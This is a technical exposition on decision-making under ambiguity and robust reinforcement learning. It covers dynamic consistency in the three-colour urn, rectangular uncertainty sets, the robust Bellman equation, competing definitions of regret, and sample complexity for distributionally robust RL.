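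The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball and will first announce only whether it is yellow. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow and a bet that pays 1 if it is red or yellow. The chance of winning is exactly 2/3 for "black or yellow", but it could be as low as 1/3 for "red or yellow" because there may be no yellow balls, so a maximin agent chooses "black or yellow".

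Suppose the announcement is "not yellow". If the chance of black was $p$, Bayes' rule now gives

$$P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{p}{1/3+p},\qquad P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+p}.$$

As $p$ ranges from 0 to 2/3, the first of these probabilities rises from 0 to 2/3 and the second falls from 1 to 1/3. The worst case is therefore 0 for the bet that wins on black and 1/3 for the bet that wins on red, so the agent prefers to switch. If the announcement had been "yellow", both bets would have won. An agent that is free to switch therefore ends up in effect with "red or yellow", which it had valued at half as much as "black or yellow".

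The reversal also occurs under less extreme ignorance. Epstein and Schneider use the same proportions but let the chance of the second colour range only from 1/6 to 1/2. The two worst cases are then 2/3 and 1/2 before the announcement, and 1/3 and 2/5 after it.

Another well-known rule, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that gave the announcement its highest probability. "Not yellow" is most likely when there are no yellow balls, so the agent concludes that 60 balls are black and stays with its bet. But if the bets are changed so that yellow pays nothing, the agent first chooses red, because red has a 1/3 chance of winning and black's chance may be 0. After hearing "not yellow", it gives black a 2/3 chance and wants to switch.

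No rule that depends only on what may still happen can avoid both reversals. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff describe the two pairs of bets for an urn with 120 balls. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, both problems become the same choice between a bet on red and a bet on black. An agent that follows consequentialism, the principle that only the remaining possibilities matter, must then choose the same colour in both, even though it had planned to choose different colours.

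The agent can avoid abandoning its earlier plan by letting its update depend on that plan. For example, after choosing "black or yellow", it could update only those distributions in which black had a chance of at least 1/3. The worst-case probability is then 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent keeps its bet. If it had planned to bet on red in the other problem, it would update a different part of the set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel that generalises credal sets, also makes the update depend on what the agent would have received in cases that did not occur.

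An agent that can commit to a policy at the start doesn't need to update its set of beliefs. It can compare complete policies by their worst cases and follow the best one. This worked for Elga's pair of bets, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps, and the agent loses the convenience of working backwards from the end.

Economists disagree about how serious the conflict is. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a rule that evaluates bets backwards and respects consequentialism, but an agent following it may care when it learns something even if it cannot act on the news. Hill (2020) argues that the usual mathematical statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people made choices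 about a variant of the three-colour urn both before and after a signal. Most subjects who were neutral towards ambiguity satisfied both principles, as a Bayesian would.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and restrict the sets of distributions that an agent may hold. Suppose the agent will first learn whether an event $F$ has happened. Its credal set $\kappa$ is rectangular if, for any three members $\mu$, $\mu'$ and $\mu''$, the combination

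$$\mu(F)\,\mu'(\,\cdot\mid F)+\mu(F^c)\,\mu''(\,\cdot\mid F^c)$$

is also a member, where $F^c$ means that $F$ has not happened. In other words, the agent may take the chance of the first piece of news from one distribution and its beliefs after each possible piece of news from others. With more than two stages, the condition applies at every stage.

The three-colour urn fails this test. One distribution in the set gives yellow a probability of 0. Another gives black a probability of 0, so under the second, a ball that isn't yellow must be red. Their combination gives red a probability of 1, which is impossible with 30 red balls out of 90.

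Adding this and all the other combinations produces the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The chance of yellow then ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red given "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1 independently of it. The worst cases become:

| Bet | Original set, beforehand | Original set, after "not yellow" | Rectangular set, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
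| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the rectangular set, the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never wants to switch. But it gives up the choice most people find natural because of a distribution it knows to be false.

Epstein and Schneider prove that if an agent uses the maximin rule after every history, its preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. They conclude from the urn example that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. In their view, the rectangular set combines the laws that the agent considers possible with the agent's reasoning backwards from the future. They describe it as the smallest enlargement that this reasoning requires, and warn against reading it as a list of those laws.

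Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If the first announcement were whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, since the chance of red is known and the share of black among the other balls can be anything. The ambiguous random walk is rectangular by construction. If an agent specifies a set of probabilities for the next step after each history, these determine exactly one rectangular set, so requiring rectangularity causes no difficulty when the uncertainty concerns one step at a time.

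### The robust Bellman equation

That one-step structure is what an agent needs to plan in a robust MDP. Assume that it knows the rewards and the set $\mathcal P_{sa}$ of possible distributions over next states for every state $s$ and action $a$. Assume also that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $v(s)$ be the best worst-case total that the agent can obtain from state $s$. It satisfies

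$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the theory of this robust Bellman equation in 2005. Satia and Lave had studied such models as early as 1973. When each set contains only one distribution, the minimum disappears and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP.

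One evaluation of the right-hand side is called a backup. Take the shopkeeper and her stock again, and suppose that the current estimates are 20 for a full shelf and 10 for an empty one, with $\gamma=0.9$. Ordering more stock earns 1 today after costs, and the shelf will be full tomorrow with a chance between 0.6 and 0.8. Waiting earns 3 today, but the chance of a full shelf is between 0.2 and 0.8. Nature picks the lowest chance in each case:

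$$\text{order: } 1+0.9(0.6\cdot 20+0.4\cdot 10)=15.4,$$
$$\text{wait: } 3+0.9(0.2\cdot 20+0.8\cdot 10)=13.8.$$

The backup gives 15.4, and the shopkeeper orders. If she had used the midpoint of each interval, waiting would have looked better, with a value of 16.5 compared with 16.3 for ordering.

The agent can start with any estimates and repeat the backup for every state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the unique solution of the equation. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds reduce the error to below 1 per cent of its initial size. The extra work compared with an ordinary MDP is computing the minimum. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this can be done efficiently for many common sets, such as all distributions within a given distance of an estimate.

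The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, which is valid only if nature can make all those worst choices together. The set of complete transition laws must therefore contain every combination of choices from the sets $\mathcal P_{sa}$. This is Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity applied to MDPs, and researchers call such sets "sa-rectangular". Once the agent has fixed its policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the distributions it may choose and its reward is the agent's loss. Nature can solve this MDP state by state, just as an agent can solve its own. Nature gains nothing by changing its choices over time, because the worst choice for the agent in each state depends only on the values of the next states, which stay the same.

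A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets nature's choice for one action in a state restrict its choice for another action in the same state, but not in a different state. The urn is an example, since more red balls always mean fewer black ones. The agent may then need to randomise, as it did with the free ticket, so the maximum in the equation is over probability distributions on actions. The set must also be convex, because otherwise the best policy may depend on the past.

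Grand-Clément shows why convexity is needed with an example in which an agent alternates between a base and one of two rooms. The good room gives a reward of 1 and the bad room gives 0. One action always leads to the good room and the other to the bad room, but nature fixes which is which at the start, and the agent isn't told. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random on every visit, which guarantees an expected discounted reward of about 2.37 when $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that chooses at random once and remembers which room it reached guarantees about 4.29. If the set is convex, nature may also choose a law under which both actions lead to the good room half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and the guarantee is again about 2.37. In a convex rectangular model with known sets, the agent can therefore plan without trying to learn what nature will do.

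### Planning with sets that are not rectangular

Rectangularity is also necessary for the robust Bellman equation to give the right value in general. Grand-Clément proves that the equation's s-rectangular form is right for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the convex hull of the set of transition laws is s-rectangular. If it isn't, then for some rewards the separate minima add up to a loss that no single law in the set can produce.

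Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that planning with general non-rectangular sets is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for every such problem would also efficiently solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method. Even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors that relates this task to finding a round trip through a network of towns.

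The agent has only one action, which moves it from town to town, and it earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along the existing roads, but the probabilities of moving into each town must add up to 1. This condition ties together the choices in different towns, so the set isn't rectangular. It also implies that the average time between visits home is at most the number of towns, $n$. Nature minimizes the agent's total by making those visits as rare as possible. It can reduce the total to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible if and only if some route visits every town once and comes home. Computing the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a route exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

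*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that, even with rectangular transition laws, planning is NP-hard if the rewards are also uncertain and coupled across states. This holds even with finite sets and even for finding an approximately optimal policy. For $\gamma=0.9$, the proof covers any permitted error below about 0.37.

These results give an agent strong reasons to use a rectangular set, but the set may be far too pessimistic. Suppose a sailor makes a trip out and back in a steady wind and earns 1 for each fast leg. The outward leg is fast with unknown probability $p$, and because the wind is the same, the return leg is fast with probability $1-p$. The expected total is 1 for every $p$. A rectangular set that allows every $p$ for each leg also includes the case where the wind changes halfway and both legs are slow, so its worst case is 0. A similar problem arises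 when an agent estimates the transition law of each state from separate data. The rectangular set includes the case where every estimate is wrong in the harmful direction at once, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent.

Several researchers have looked for conditions that keep some of the connections between states without making planning intractable. Under one such condition, r-rectangularity, every transition distribution is built from the same few factors, which can vary independently of each other. A factor might be the weather, which affects many states at once. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, each policy has the same worst case as under the larger sa-rectangular set. Planning is then easy, but keeping the connections between states doesn't make the worst case any less pessimistic. If rewards do depend on the next state, computing a policy's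 worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor.

Another proposal, $k$-rectangularity, limits how often nature can deviate. In one version, nature can depart from a known reference law at most $k$ times. The agent can plan with the ordinary robust method after adding the number of past deviations to the state, which turns a problem with 100 states and $k=3$ into one with 400. But Grand-Clément points out that this assumes the agent can tell when nature has deviated. An agent that sees only the next state usually cannot, because the same state could have followed under the reference law.

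*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a single budget for the whole transition law. Nature may choose any law whose total distance from a reference law, measured in an Lp norm, stays within the budget, so a large deviation in one state leaves less for the others. The general hardness result doesn't apply to these sets, and the paper gives an efficient method for computing the worst case of a fixed policy. Finding the best policy is a separate problem because the agent must compare the worst cases of many policies without a robust Bellman equation to guide the search.

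## What should regret mean when nature may choose from a set?

Planning methods for robust MDPs assume that the agent knows the sets. An agent that has to learn them will lose some reward while learning, and to prove a theorem about its learning, we have to define that loss. This is easy when each action has one expected reward, but when nature may choose the expected reward, there are several reasonable definitions, and the same agent can have a loss under one and none under another.

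### Maximin regret

In the notation of Appel and Kosoy, a set-valued model $M$ assigns each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations $o$. The worst-case value of the action, $f^M(a)$, is the lower expectation of its reward $r(a,o)$ under $M(a)$, and the maximin value of the model is $\max_a f^M(a)$. An environment $\theta$ gives a distribution $\theta(h,a)$ over observations for every history $h$ and action $a$. It is consistent with $M$ if $\theta(h,a)$ belongs to $M(a)$ for every $h$ and $a$. The maximin regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is then

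$$\text{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

Because $\theta$ depends on the history, nature may change its choice every round and react to everything the agent has done, as long as its choices stay inside the sets.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has two arms. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.6. Arm B's mean may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and nature may change it from round to round. The worst-case means are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the maximin value is 0.6. An agent that always pulls A has no maximin regret. An agent that always pulls B has a maximin regret of 0.2 per round, because nature may hold B's mean at 0.4. If nature holds it at 0.9, that agent averages 0.3 more per round than the maximin value, but its regret is still 0.2 per round because the definition takes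 the maximum over nature's choices.

The distribution $\theta(h,a)$ also depends on the current action, so nature in effect moves second, after seeing the outcome of any randomisation by the agent. Kosoy restores the benefit of randomising by treating each random strategy as a separate arm. For games with states, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that Appel and Kosoy's benchmark lets the opponent see the current action. This makes the benchmark lower than the value of a game in which both players move simultaneously.

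### Other measures of loss

Hindsight regret compares the agent with the best fixed action, judged after the fact. Let $\bar r_t(a)$ be the expected reward that action $a$ would have given in round $t$, after the history that actually occurred. Hindsight regret is

$$\max_a E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar r_t(a)\Big]-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar r_t(a_t)\Big].$$

Many papers on robust MDPs instead evaluate only the policy the agent has after training. The suboptimality of a chosen action $\hat a$ is $\max_a f^M(a)-f^M(\hat a)$. Rewards during training don't count, and nature's actual choices don't matter because the measure uses only worst cases.

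The table below gives the losses per round in the two-arm example. The maximin column gives the shortfall from the maximin value in each environment, before taking the maximum over environments.

| Arm the agent always pulls | Actual mean of B | Shortfall from maximin value | Hindsight regret | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
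| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An agent can avoid maximin regret without ever finding a robust policy. If arm B keeps yielding 0.9, the agent may keep pulling it and never learn that it could yield 0.4. Kosoy and Pathak accept this in their learner, which may never identify the true constraints on nature if nature makes only some of the choices they allow. However, maximin regret is never more than the total suboptimality of the arms the agent pulls, because an arm's expected reward cannot fall below its worst case.

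The minimax regret rule, which goes back to Leonard Savage in 1951, applies to a single choice with no opportunity to learn. In the two-arm example, the largest possible regret is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so Savage's rule picks B, whereas the maximin rule picks A. An agent that may randomise follows Savage's rule by pulling B with probability 0.6, which reduces its largest expected regret to 0.12. Savage's regret compares the agent with someone who knows B's actual mean, while maximin regret compares it with someone who knows only the interval and therefore pulls A.

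Because the agent doesn't know which model is true, theorists look for a policy whose largest maximin regret over all the models in the class is small. This still applies Savage's rule across models, but uses the maximin rule within each one.

### Is the benchmark too weak?

An agent that stays on A while B pays 0.9 in every round has zero maximin regret, though it hardly seems to have learned well. Kosoy describes maximin regret as a weaker notion of regret, accepted in exchange for weaker assumptions. How weak it is depends on the models in the class. Suppose the agent also considers a second model, in which B's mean lies between 0.8 and 0.9. If B always pays 0.9, both models are true, and the narrower one has a maximin value of 0.8. The agent that stays on A then has a regret of 0.2 per round against the narrower model.

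Appel and Kosoy note the general consequence. If an agent has low regret on every model in the class, its average reward in an environment $\theta$ is close to or above

$$\max_{M\,:\,\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\ \max_a f^M(a),$$

the highest maximin value among the true models. A low-regret agent therefore does take advantage of a friendly environment, provided that some model in the class describes what is friendly about it.

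This answers only part of the objection. In the example, the agent is guaranteed about 0.8 a round, while hindsight regret requires 0.9. Adding still narrower models would close that gap, but a richer class can be harder to learn. A single round can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose B's mean is 0.9 in every round except one, when it is 0.4. The narrower model is then false, so the definition guarantees only 0.6 a round, although always pulling B would have earned almost 0.9.

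A stricter benchmark by Liu and colleagues, called empirical Nash-value regret, has the same fragility. It takes the worst case at each state only over the strategies that the opponent actually used there. If the opponent never changes its strategy, this equals hindsight regret, so an agent that stays on A has the full regret of 0.3 when B always yields 0.9. But if B yields 0.4 in even one round, the worst case includes that round and the benchmark falls to 0.6. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can still keep empirical Nash-value regret to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

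### From hindsight regret to maximin regret

Low hindsight regret always implies low maximin regret. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest worst-case value under a true model $M$. In every round, nature's distribution for $a^*$ belongs to $M(a^*)$, so

$$\bar r_t(a^*)\ \ge\ f^M(a^*)=\max_a f^M(a).$$

Adding this up over all rounds shows that always choosing $a^*$ would have earned at least $T\max_a f^M(a)$. The best fixed action in hindsight does at least as well as $a^*$. Therefore

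$$T\max_a f^M(a)-E\Big[\sum_t \bar r_t(a_t)\Big]\ \le\ \max_a E\Big[\sum_t\bar r_t(a)\Big]-E\Big[\sum_t\bar r_t(a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is the maximin benchmark and the right side is the hindsight benchmark. With $A$ arms, an agent running Exp3 therefore has maximin regret of order $\sqrt{AT\ln A}$ whichever model is true, without knowing which models are in the class. Kosoy therefore leaves the case of a few arms to adversarial bandits and studies large or infinite sets of arms.

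One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but they divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. They may also change their habits abruptly when a red light exceeds some length. To have low hindsight regret, the city would have to do nearly as well as the best of infinitely many settings. That setting could be exceptionally good, and trying similar settings might not reveal it. The possibility of such a setting doesn't raise the maximin value, because the model also allows drivers to behave in ways that don't create one.

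Hindsight regret can also miss a loss when the environment reacts to the agent, as the unforgiving opponent in the prisoner's dilemma showed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) describes the comparison as a peculiar situation in which the opponent responds to the agent's original actions while the agent secretly plays different ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds no natural interpretation of hindsight regret in this case. Both papers use policy regret, which compares the agent with a fixed action under the responses that action would have caused. An agent that always defects against the unforgiving opponent has a policy regret of almost 2 per round.

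A bound on policy regret would also bound maximin regret, since always choosing $a^*$ earns at least its worst-case value however nature responds. But the 2012 paper proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$. For example, one opening move may end all later rewards, and the agent cannot know in advance which move to avoid. If nature's responses depend only on a limited number of recent rounds, the agent can repeat each action in a long block, so that most of the block shows nature's response to that action alone. With finitely many arms, this keeps policy regret to order $T^{2/3}$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes, for games with states, that the opponent's strategy depends only on the learner's last few policies.

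### Why states can make hindsight regret exponential

In an episodic problem, one can treat each policy for a whole episode as an arm. The reduction from hindsight to maximin regret still holds, but the number of arms is now exponential in the length of the episode. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that a learner cannot always avoid paying for this. In their setting, a learner and an opponent jointly determine the rewards and the next state, and the learner never sees the opponent's actions. For episodes of $H$ steps, there is a game in which every algorithm has hindsight regret over $K$ episodes of order at least

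$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\}.$$

The game needs only two states and two learner actions at each step, and four actions for the opponent.

The proof uses a combination lock with a secret string of bits $x_1,\dots,x_H$ that stays the same throughout. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and in every episode the opponent chooses at random which label marks the right path at that step. On the right path, the correct action matches the label if $x_h=0$ and is the opposite if $x_h=1$. A wrong action takes the learner off the path for the rest of the episode. The only reward comes at the end, and it is slightly more likely if the learner is still on the path.

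Because the opponent chooses the labels at random, they look like coin tosses to the learner whether or not it is on the path. Only the final reward, which is noisy, gives information about the string. Finding the string is therefore as hard as finding the best of $2^H$ arms. With $H=20$ there are about a million strings, so regret grows linearly for roughly the first million episodes. The fixed policy that follows the secret string does better in hindsight than the learner.

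Maximin regret avoids this problem because the opponent could have hurt the learner much more. Two of the opponent's four actions determine the next state whatever the learner does, so it can always force the less favourable ending. The learner can guarantee only the lower reward, so even one that acts at random has no maximin regret. Tian and colleagues therefore use the minimax value of the game as their benchmark and give an algorithm whose regret grows as $K^{2/3}$.

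A simpler example in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows how a policy chosen in hindsight can score well by fitting noise. The opponent tosses a fair coin at every step, and the learner earns 1 if its last action matches the last toss. There is nothing to learn, so every learner earns one half per episode on average. But if there are fewer than $2^{H-2}$ episodes, each episode's sequence of earlier tosses is usually unique. A policy chosen afterwards can use that sequence to look up the last toss, and it earns at least 3/4 per episode on average. The learner's regret is therefore at least a quarter of the number of episodes.

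### Why a purely pessimistic agent may never explore

A maximin agent can fail to learn which model is true if it combines the sets from all the models and plans for the worst case of the result. In the two-arm example, the wider model already contains the narrower one, so the combined interval for B runs from 0.4 to 0.9. The agent pulls A, and A's rewards contain no information about B. If the narrower model is true, the agent loses at least 0.2 a round for as long as it runs.

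An agent that values complete plans by their worst case never tries B, however many rounds remain in which it could use what it learned. Over $T$ rounds, always pulling A guarantees $0.6T$. Any plan that sometimes tries B guarantees less, because nature may hold B at 0.4, and each trial then earns 0.2 less than pulling A would.

Economists call this a self-confirming choice, in which a person's beliefs agree with all the evidence their own behaviour produces. In 2015, Pierpaolo Battigalli and co-authors showed that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as people become more averse to ambiguity. A person who repeats one strategy in a stable environment learns what payoffs to expect from it but remains uncertain about untried ones. The more they dislike that uncertainty, the more attractive the familiar strategy becomes.

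The remedy is to be optimistic about which model is true and pessimistic about what nature will do within it. Kosoy's algorithm keeps the hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out, finds the one with the highest maximin value, and plays that hypothesis's maximin arm. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm likewise chooses the arm with the best worst case under an optimistic estimate.

A simple version for the two-arm example starts with B, on the assumption that its mean is at least 0.8. After $n$ pulls, the agent compares its total reward with

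$$0.8n-\sqrt{n\ln T}.$$

The agent switches to A for good the first time B's total falls below that threshold. If the narrower model is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most $1/T$ by a standard concentration bound, so the expected regret is less than 1. If only the wider model is true, the agent leaves B before B's total falls far below $0.6n$. The agent's loss against A is then at most about $1.25\ln T+1$, or about 18 over a million rounds. For example, if nature holds B at 0.4, the agent leaves after roughly 86 pulls. If nature gives high rewards at first and low rewards later, the early surplus offsets part of the later loss, and the same limit applies.

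Optimism within a model would fail because an agent that expected 0.9 from B under the wider model could receive 0.4 in every round without finding evidence against that model, which allows 0.4. By contrast, a mean below 0.8 is evidence against the narrower model. The agent can therefore risk testing the narrower model's worst-case value, since nature can keep the mean below that value for only a limited time before the agent rejects the model.

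The designer must therefore decide which uncertainty to represent with separate models and which to include within a single model. If B's mean is fixed but unknown, each possible value is a separate model, and a low-regret agent must eventually earn 0.9 if that is the true mean. If nature may change the mean each round, the whole interval belongs to one model, and the agent may keep choosing A.

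## What can be learned when the size and shape of the uncertainty set are known?

A designer who trains a robot in simulation expects the real world to differ from the simulation, but not by much. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning studies agents that train under one transition law and must then perform well under any law close to it. The training environment is an ordinary MDP, and the agent doesn't know its transition law, called the centre. Each possible centre defines a separate model, which includes the deviations from that centre that nature may choose. The designer decides in advance how to measure those deviations and how large they may be.

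All the data come from the centre of the uncertainty set, so the agent faces no adversary while it learns. Researchers measure the suboptimality of the learned policy and ask how many samples the agent needs to bring it below some $\varepsilon$.

### Three kinds of ball

A ball contains every distribution whose distance from the centre is at most a given radius $\sigma$. Let $p_0$ be the centre's distribution over next states for one state and action, and let $p$ be another distribution. The three most common measures of distance are

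$$\text{total variation: } \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-p_0(s')|,$$
$$\text{chi-squared: } \sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-p_0(s'))^2}{p_0(s')},$$
$$\text{Kullback–Leibler (KL): } \sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{p_0(s')}.$$

Most papers use a separate ball for each state and action, which makes the set rectangular, so the agent can plan with the robust Bellman equation. Each backup requires finding the lowest expected value of the next state over the distributions in a ball. With a thousand states, this seems to require searching over distributions with a thousand entries.

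Duality reduces the search to a single number. For total variation and chi-squared, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use formulas that follow from Iyengar's work of 2005. Let $V$ be the value of the next state, and let $[V]_\alpha$ be the same value capped at $\alpha$. The worst case over a total-variation ball is

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{E_{p_0}[V]_\alpha-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\},$$

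and over a chi-squared ball it is

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{E_{p_0}[V]_\alpha-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}([V]_\alpha)}\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ ranges from the lowest to the highest value of $V$. For a KL ball, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln E_{p_0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

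All three formulas contain only expectations and variances under the centre, which the agent can estimate from its samples.

The shopkeeper's chance of a full shelf after ordering was between 0.6 and 0.8, which is a total-variation ball of radius 0.1 around 0.7. A full shelf was worth 20 and an empty one 10, so the expected value under the centre is 17. With $\alpha=20$, the first formula gives $17-0.1\cdot(20-10)=16$, which is also the expected value when the chance is 0.6. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.048 gives $17-\sqrt{0.048\cdot21}$, again about 16. A KL ball of radius 0.023 has the same worst case, so a radius means little unless the distance is specified.

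These three balls match for the shelf but differ for rare events. Suppose the centre gives the shop a 0.001 chance of burning down. Nature can raise this to 0.101 in the total-variation ball, but only to about 0.008 in the chi-squared ball and 0.013 in the KL ball. If the centre gives a fire no chance, the chi-squared and KL balls don't allow one either, because any positive chance would make both distances infinite. The total-variation ball still allows a chance of 0.1. Many papers add a condition to the definition to exclude events that are impossible under the centre. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, drop that condition and prove that the dual formula still holds.

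### Learning from a simulator

The least restrictive form of data access is a simulator that the agent can query at any state and action. The agent draws $N$ next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs and uses the observed frequencies to estimate the centre of the uncertainty set. It then takes the ball of radius $\sigma$ around this estimate as the uncertainty set and repeats the robust Bellman backup until the values converge. Shi et al. and Wang et al. analyse this method.

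Let $H_\gamma=1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter when the discount factor is $\gamma$. The table gives the total number of samples for rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability under the centre. The last column compares each ball with an ordinary MDP for $H_\gamma=100$, using the three radii from the shopkeeper's example and $p_{\min}=0.05$.

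| Ball | Samples that suffice | Samples that some problems require | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | $\frac{SA\,H_\gamma^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | the same | 1 |
| Total variation, $\sigma<1$ | $\frac{SA\,H_\gamma^2\min\{H_\gamma,1/\sigma\}}{\varepsilon^2}$ | the same | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | $\frac{SA\,H_\gamma^4(1+\sigma)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA\,\sigma\max\{1,\,H_\gamma^4/(1+\sigma)^4\}}{\varepsilon^2}$ if $\sigma\ge\frac{1}{4H_\gamma}$ | 4 to 105 |
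| KL, $\sigma\le1$ | $\frac{SA\,H_\gamma^3}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\big\{e^{2\sigma/p_{\min}},1+\frac{2\sqrt\sigma}{p_{\min}},\frac{2}{p_{\min}}\big\}+\sqrt\sigma H_\gamma\Big)$ | $\frac{SA\,H_\gamma^3}{\varepsilon^2}\max\big\{1,\sigma e^\sigma H_\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{p_{\min}H_\gamma}\big\}$ if $\sigma\ge\frac{1}{H_\gamma}$ | 2 to 18 |

Shi and colleagues found that learning a robust MDP takes fewer samples than learning an ordinary MDP when the uncertainty set is a total-variation ball, but can take more when it is a chi-squared ball. Earlier bounds could not establish either result because the upper bounds for robust MDPs were above the number of samples an ordinary MDP requires and the lower bounds were below it.

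Total variation is cheap because nature can always send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$. Let $D_h$ be the gap between the best and worst states' robust values with $h$ steps left. One step adds at most 1 to the gap, and only a share $1-\sigma$ of the later gap survives nature's move, so

$$D_h\le 1+(1-\sigma)D_{h-1}.$$

The gap between any state's value and the worst state's value therefore never exceeds $1/\sigma$, however long the agent acts. With $\sigma=0.1$, the gap is at most 10, whereas in an ordinary MDP with 100 steps it can be 100. Values that vary less are easier to estimate. The robust problem is easier than the ordinary one because the agent's current actions have less effect on rewards far in the future if nature may have moved it to the worst state by then. According to Wang and colleagues, the best possible bound for balls measured in an $L_p$ norm has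 the same form.

A chi-squared ball magnifies small errors in the estimated probability of a rare event. If a disaster has probability $p$ under the distribution at the centre of the ball, nature can raise it to $p+\sqrt{\sigma p(1-p)}$. With $\sigma=1$, nature can raise a probability of 0.0001 to 0.010, and a probability of 0.0004 to 0.020. The agent needs thousands of samples to tell these two cases apart, which it must do to know its worst case to within 0.01. In a total-variation ball, nature adds $\sigma$ to both probabilities, so the worst cases differ by only 0.0003.

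The chi-squared bounds match when $\sigma$ is about 1, where learning takes $H_\gamma$ times as many samples as in an ordinary MDP. But a radius of 1 is large enough that the set around a fair coin includes a coin that always lands tails. At the shopkeeper's radius, the lower bound implies only about a fourfold increase in samples. For much larger sets, the number of samples needed is uncertain. With $\sigma=100$ and $H_\gamma=100$, the upper bound is about $10^8$ times the lower one.

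Early bounds for KL balls contained a factor of $e^{H_\gamma}$, which is about $10^{43}$ for $H_\gamma=100$. Later proofs removed it, and by 2025 the best general bound was of order $SA\,H_\gamma^4/(p_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of this order for s-rectangular sets. That bound doesn't fall as the radius shrinks, although a ball of radius zero is an ordinary MDP. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that has the same order as the one for an ordinary MDP once the radius $\sigma$ is below both $1/H_\gamma^2$ and $p_{\min}$.

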